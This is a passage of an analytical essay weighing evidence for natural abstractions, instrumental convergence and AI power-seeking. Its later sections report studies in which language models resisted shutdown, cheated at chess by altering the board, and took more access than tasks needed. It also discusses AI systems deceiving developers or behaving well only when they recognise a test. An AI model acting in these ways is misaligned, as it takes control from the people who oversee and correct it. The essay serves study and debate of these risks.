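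These findings support different parts of the hypothesis, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as though each tested the whole would be a mistake. Physics supports the existence of compact summaries, animal vision supports convergence on simple features, and word learning supports convergence among humans. Only the work on neural networks directly tests whether machines come to share human concepts, and that work depends the most on human choices.

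### From shared concepts to safe behaviour

*The Plan* proposes to look through an AI system's internal concepts for a good target, then redirect the system's own search for solutions towards that target. For this to make the system safe, three things have to be true:

1. The system has the concepts that matter to people, or others from which people could work them out.
2. People can find those concepts inside it.
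3. The system acts on them.

The agreement across fields gives some support to the first claim, mainly for physical objects and broad categories. The claim is harder to support for human values. Wentworth once gave a probability of at least 85% that the things humans care about are natural abstractions, but was less sure about human values themselves, partly because they differ so much between cultures. A commenter on *The Plan* argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work. Similarly, Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, but he suspects it might have no concept of something being "easy to understand", because ease depends on the mind doing the understanding. None of the four fields provides much evidence against these doubts, since edges, gases and chess positions exist outside the mind that represents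 them.

The second claim gets less support. In principle, researchers can use Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions to decide what to look for. Suppose a network predicts rolls of a biased die. If some pattern of its activity accounts for the whole connection between the first 500 rolls and the next 500, and researchers can estimate that pattern from either set, the pattern must carry nearly the same information as the bias. Nobody has shown that this works for a concept like honesty, where it isn't clear what would correspond to the two sets of rolls. Chan and colleagues think interpretability research is already making progress on what networks' internal activity means. Wentworth replied that its successes have mostly involved small, simple circuits, such as edge detectors.

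The agreement does not support the third claim. A fraudster can understand honesty without being honest, and an AI system that predicts people accurately will probably need some concept of what they want, whether or not it pursues the same things. Redirecting the system's search also assumes that it has one identifiable search process, which is a claim about its design rather than its concepts.

Stronger evidence for the first claim alone may do little to raise the chance that all three are true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first claim has an 80% chance of being true, the second has a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third has a 20% chance if both are. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. If evidence from many fields made the first claim certain, that chance would rise only to 10%.

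Shared concepts could make some dangers worse. To deceive its developers during training, an AI system needs a good idea of what they are trying to reward. It will acquire that concept more easily if the concept is a natural abstraction. So researchers who find the concept of human approval inside a system still need to learn what the system uses it for. They could test this by altering the concept and checking whether the system starts to pursue different goals or only makes worse predictions about people.

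## Carrying a theory over to future AI: the case of power-seeking

Researchers can alter a concept inside an AI system only if the system exists, but many safety theories matter mainly for what they imply about systems nobody has built. A theory's success in biology and economics may give little reason to believe what it implies about AI. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse came across this problem while disagreeing with Larry Laudan about Whewell.

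Hesse's reply to Laudan, *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions and Predictions* (1971), considers a theory that entails three laws. Scientists proposed the theory to explain the first law, which they had already confirmed. Laudan took Whewell to be asking how much more they should trust the theory if they then confirm the second. Hesse asked how much more they should expect the third to hold, before anyone has checked it, because the theory entails it. Safety arguments need an answer to Hesse's question, where the third law describes how future AI will behave.

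Suppose a theory consists only of two unconnected claims, that organisms hoard resources and that advanced AI systems will too. If biologists confirm the claim about organisms, the theory as a whole becomes more probable, but the claim about AI does not. In the same way, a finding about bacteria did not make the other half of the stapled theory more probable.

Scientists do sometimes predict new kinds of events with confidence. *Metaphysics and 'Valid Inductions'* describes Hesse's discussion of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of the first atomic bomb. Nobody had seen such an explosion, but physicists had good reason to expect one because nuclear theory connected it to their laboratory evidence. They had found that when a nucleus of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases two or three neutrons on average, each of which can split another nucleus. The bomb would contain the same kind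 of nuclei, so the mechanism would be present there too.

Evidence from other fields raises the probability of a theory's prediction about AI much more when the theory's mechanism is likely to be present in AI. Let g be the probability that the theory is right about the earlier cases, m the probability that its prediction about AI is true if the theory is right about those cases, and b the probability that the prediction is true if the theory is wrong about them. The probability of the prediction is then gm + (1 − g)b. Suppose evidence from several fields raises g from 30% to 90%, and b is 20%. If the mechanism is almost certainly present in AI, so that m is 90%, the probability of the prediction rises from 41% to 83%. If m is only 30%, it rises from 23% to 29%.

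### What instrumental convergence says

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". He listed five things that would help with most goals: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. In his example, an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate people who might get in its way. Later writers have mostly grouped these aims under the term "power".

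Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that humanity will permanently lose control of its future if they succeed. He accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* about becoming a billionaire, which would be useful but isn't worth the time it would take. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the third claim, but much of the evidence supports only the first.

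### Organisms, firms and states

Nearly all organisms gather resources and avoid being killed, but this is a poor test of whether agents with different goals converge. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so organisms are more like agents that share a single goal. They also sacrifice survival when it doesn't serve that goal. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way to spawn and die afterwards, and the male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while mating. A believer in instrumental convergence would expect this, since survival is only a means, but any biologist would expect it without that theory.

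The mechanism is also different. An animal avoids danger because doing so helped its ancestors leave more descendants. It doesn't need to work out that staying alive would help with its other plans. Developers do discard AI models, but usually because the models perform badly, not because they fail to protect themselves.

Firms make very different products, but most seek profit, and those that run out of money disappear. Charities are a better test because their goals vary more. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio, and after a vaccine arrived it turned to birth defects instead of closing. But the Atlantic Philanthropies, a large foundation, deliberately gave away all its money and shut down in 2020. To find out which outcome is typical, someone could list charities that achieved their original aim and count how many closed.

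Nearly all states raise taxes and keep armies, even those with opposed ideologies. But Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and Czechoslovakia's parliament voted to dissolve the country. States that neglected their defence have often been conquered, so selection could again explain the pattern. People also run both firms and states, so these cases may add little to what we already know about human ambition.

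### Theorems about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to prove part of the claim mathematically. As a simple example, suppose an AI system can either shut down or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. These four endings are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the system, but we don't know which is worth what. There are 24 ways to assign the values, and shutdown is the best ending in 6 of them. A system that always picks the best ending therefore stays on in the other 18.

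Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as how well an agent can expect to do from a position, averaged over the rewards it might have. In the example, power is 1.5 for a system that has shut down and 2.75 for one still on and able to choose any of the three rooms. They proved that if one position's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, the first position has at least as much power as the second for most ways of shuffling the rewards. Under some further conditions, moving to the position with more options also tends to be the best choice.

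The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, that it faces a finite set of states, and that each state has a fixed reward. "Most" means most ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on treating shutdown as a single state. Developers could replace it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. If six kinds of dream replaced the single shutdown in the example, there would be nine endings, and a dream would be the best one two-thirds of the time. If we trust this count, developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. Rejecting it because a sensible system would value all the dreams about equally means giving up the assumption that rewards could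 be shuffled freely, which makes the original count unreliable too.

He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling. Someone could help an old woman across the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values of these four actions, a crime would rank highest three times in four. But a decent person doesn't have a 75% chance of committing a crime, because their values come from their upbringing and understanding of morality, not from a random shuffle.

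Defenders can reply that developers control an AI system's values less well than they would like, and that counting gives a rough default for whatever training fails to settle. This reply is reasonable, but the argument then depends on how much remains unsettled after training, which the theorems don't cover.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants that an advanced AI's desires might be random and asks what a rational agent with such desires would do. In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, so the chance that the agent chooses to acquire resources is no better than 50%. But Gallow finds that such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are predictable, to preserve its desires in many situations, and to choose actions that lead to more choices later.

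The bias towards preserving desires is the closest to Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later take whichever of two prizes it prefers, or change its desires in a way that will certainly make it take the first prize. There are three possible results, and two of them involve keeping its desires. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a two-thirds chance of keeping its desires. (Even this is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

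The bias towards later choices is not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. All else equal, the agent is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. Tarsney compares situations by the range of results an agent could bring about, including gambles. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually offers everything death does and more, at least roughly, because a living agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead.

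Gallow and Tarsney differ mainly over what an agent can care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's can also care about how they get there, so an AI that calculates pi might not want to interrupt its calculation to seize power. Tarsney acknowledges this possibility but suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it. This makes sense for an unknown agent, but developers of real AI systems know something about how those systems were trained, and often train them specifically not to take power.

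Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 50% chance and leaves the others with about 17% each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and hates the fourth prefers the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of 83%. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 50% chance of that outcome instead of 33%. So we can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about what the agent wants.

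This problem mostly disappears if an AI system has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome it chose. Nearly every goal would then be easier to achieve. But if many AI systems and people hold each other in check, as powerful people do today, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting how they will behave. An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, several friends order a pizza, and each is willing to accept any toppings another suggests, so each has complete power over the order.

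Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, criticises a different step. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme resources would promote almost any goal, and whether it would depends on what "promote" means. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the claim about extreme resources. A defender could avoid the word, as Tarsney does, by asking which action has the best expected result. That seems a fair way to avoid the objection, but the defender then has to consider the downsides of acquiring resources. Gallow points out that if an AI's goal is to fetch milk as soon as possible, collecting resources first would only delay it.

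### Tests on language models

Researchers can now look for this behaviour in AI systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach language to apes, describes an experiment in which models were told to shut down while solving mathematics problems. Some occasionally blocked the shutdown, even after explicit instructions not to. In another experiment, models playing chess against a much stronger program sometimes cheated by altering the board, especially if researchers had told them they could not win by normal play.

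In more ordinary work the behaviour seems rare. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models administer a simulated computer and checked whether they took more access or resources than their tasks required. An automated judge flagged possible cases, and human reviewers confirmed power-seeking in 40 of 2,800 tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. The model with the highest rate often started tasks that nobody had assigned yet, apparently out of confusion. The judge flagged every run in which researchers explicitly asked a model to seek power, so the low rates don't appear to result from the judge missing obvious cases.

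Power-seeking was about nine times as common on tasks that took a model 16 to 20 steps as on tasks that took five or fewer. Instrumental convergence could explain this, since extra access is more useful to a model that is stuck. But a longer task also gives a model more chances to do something wrong, and a confused model may take more steps. Threatening to terminate models that failed too many tests did not make power-seeking more common overall, although one model went back and repaired earlier work to stay above the pass mark.

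The result also depends on how power-seeking is defined. Azarm and colleagues list resisting shutdown or oversight as a common sign of it, but they separately scored refusals to obey a genuine security instruction to abandon a task, as resistance to a change of goal. One model refused 60–70% of the time, usually on the grounds that the instruction might be forged. Counting these refusals as power-seeking would probably have made the study's headline finding much more alarming, but it would have been misleading if the models were honestly mistaken about who was giving the instruction.

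Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a single model through its training. The later stages used reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. An automated judge classed the model's reasoning as power-seeking or similar on 25% of 76 test prompts before the reinforcement learning, 46% early in it and 12% at the end. Between the start and the end, the verdict changed to harmless on 13 prompts and from harmless to power-seeking or similar on 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

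So training a model to succeed at tasks does not always make it talk more about seeking power. But the test measured only what the model wrote, and two automated judges agreed on 55% of answers at the peak, compared with the 50% expected if each had flagged half the answers at random.

Even a clear case of power-seeking can have other explanations. Language models learn from text written by people, who mostly want to stay alive, and from many stories in which machines resist being switched off. A prompt can also suggest the behaviour by mentioning a threat or stressing that the model must win. A model that has often been rewarded for finishing tasks may ignore a shutdown command only because it is still working on one.

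Researchers could tell these explanations apart by making extra access useful in half the runs and useless in the rest, without changing the wording of the prompt. Instrumental convergence implies that, across many different goals, a model will seek access mainly when it is useful. If the model is imitating stories, its behavior should depend more on the wording. Imitation could still be dangerous, but developers might be able to remove it by changing the training text.

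### Scoring the claim

It is hard to say what evidence would contradict instrumental convergence. Bostrom's version applies to "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so a defender can treat almost any counterexample as an exception. Researchers also define "power" differently. Turner and colleagues define it as the ability to achieve many goals, while Azarm and colleagues count only what a model takes beyond the needs of its task. A model that acquires exactly the access its task requires therefore gains power under Turner's definition but not under Azarm's.

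The agreement across fields adds little, because there is no shared number that has to match in all of them. The fields are also only partly independent. Human motives shape firms, states and the text from which language models learn. The theorems formalize an argument that people already found convincing, so they are not a separate observation.

A false theory could also fit many of the examples. Sharadin notes that Immanuel Kant and John Rawls started from similar reasoning and reached much more optimistic conclusions. On one common reading, Kant argued that people with almost any goals will sometimes need help, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. Someone who believed agents converge on cooperation could cite symbiosis in biology, trade between firms and alliances between states. That list is about as convincing as the list for power-seeking, so such examples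 do little to favour either theory.

The table scores the claim that highly capable AI agents with very different goals will usually seek resources and continued operation beyond what their tasks need. It gives a low and a high likelihood ratio for each field, based on judgement rather than measurement. The ratios for organisms, firms and states are small because the claim is about AI. Each ratio treats the evidence in the rows above as already known, to avoid counting shared sources twice. For language models, the low ratio is based mainly on the low rates in ordinary work, and the high ratio mainly on the shutdown and chess experiments.

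The last two columns show the final probability for a reader who starts by giving the claim a 10% chance. In each column, one field's ratio is set to its low or high value, and the others are set to a middle value (the square root of low times high).

| Field | Low ratio | High ratio | Final probability, low | Final probability, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 1 | 1.5 | 19% | 27% |
| Firms and states | 1 | 1.3 | 21% | 25% |
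| Theorems | 1 | 3 | 15% | 34% |
| Tests on language models | 0.4 | 3 | 10% | 45% |

With every field's ratio at its middle value, the joint ratio is about 2.6 and the final probability is 23%. The final probability falls to 4% if all the ratios are low and rises to 66% if all are high. Of all the fields, the tests on language models affect the result most, so better experiments on AI would be more useful than further examples from biology or history. But the starting probability matters even more. With the middle ratios, someone who starts at 1% ends at 3%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 73%.

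None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also require AI systems to want far more power than their tasks need, be able to get it, and use it in ways that permanently disempower people.

### The argument from human evolution

Another common safety argument relies on one case, human evolution, instead of several fields. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex, friendship and status, and who often use contraception. Training may likewise produce AI systems that do well by their developers' standard but pursue other goals.

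Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things. This case is especially relevant because evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence without copying it from somewhere else. Small AI systems have shown something similar. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Examples like this support the argument better than more facts about humans would, because they come from the training process that the argument is about.

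Critics reply that AI training differs from evolution in important ways. Developers can, though imperfectly, explain to a system what they are training it to do, inspect its internals and test it in unusual situations before release. None of this was possible in the evolution of early humans. Thorstad also argues that systems trained on a broad range of human text are much less likely to confuse keys with chests. He gave GPT-4o the single aim of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but its answer is weaker evidence of how it would act with real power.

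People also use human evolution to argue that AI abilities may increase suddenly, since humans overtook other apes quickly. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Richard Ngo replies that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for developing technology, because they had no culture in which knowledge could build up. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so they won't get a large boost from suddenly acquiring it. Ngo's reply is a good way to question an analogy because it identifies a part of the mechanism that is missing in the new case.

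A rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much evidence one case can add. If something has happened in s out of n cases, and we knew nothing beforehand about how common it was, the chance that it will happen in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no cases, the chance that a process of this kind produces unintended goals is 50%. Counting human evolution as one case where this happened raises the chance to 67%. If there is only a 50% chance that AI training is similar enough to count as the same kind of process, the chance for AI training is 58%.

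The result also depends on which cases people include. Breeders selected dogs partly for friendliness, and most dogs seem to like people. Counting dogs as a case on the other side would bring the 67% back down to 50%. A defender could object that dogs are not intelligent enough to be relevant, but the agent that collected keys was much less intelligent than a dog.

### Counting failures and successes

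If bad behaviour in a test makes it more probable that AI systems will have dangerous goals, good behaviour in the same test must make it less probable, though perhaps only slightly. People who expect such goals often overlook this, counting each failure of alignment as evidence for their view but dismissing good behaviour because the system may be too weak to misbehave or may be pretending.

Suppose a system with dangerous goals would misbehave in a certain test 10% of the time, and a safe system only 1% of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and a pass has a ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. So it is reasonable to give one failure much more weight than one pass, but about 24 independent passes would cancel the failure.

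If a dangerous system could recognise a test and would always behave well in it, passing the test would be no evidence that a system is safe. Failing it would be no evidence of this kind of danger either, because such a system would have passed. Anyone who expects AI systems to hide their goals should therefore say before a test whether the system could recognise it, and help design tests it could not recognise. Likewise, developers who advertise their successes and blame every failure on a misleading prompt should check whether the prompts in the tests their system passed made good behaviour unusually easy.
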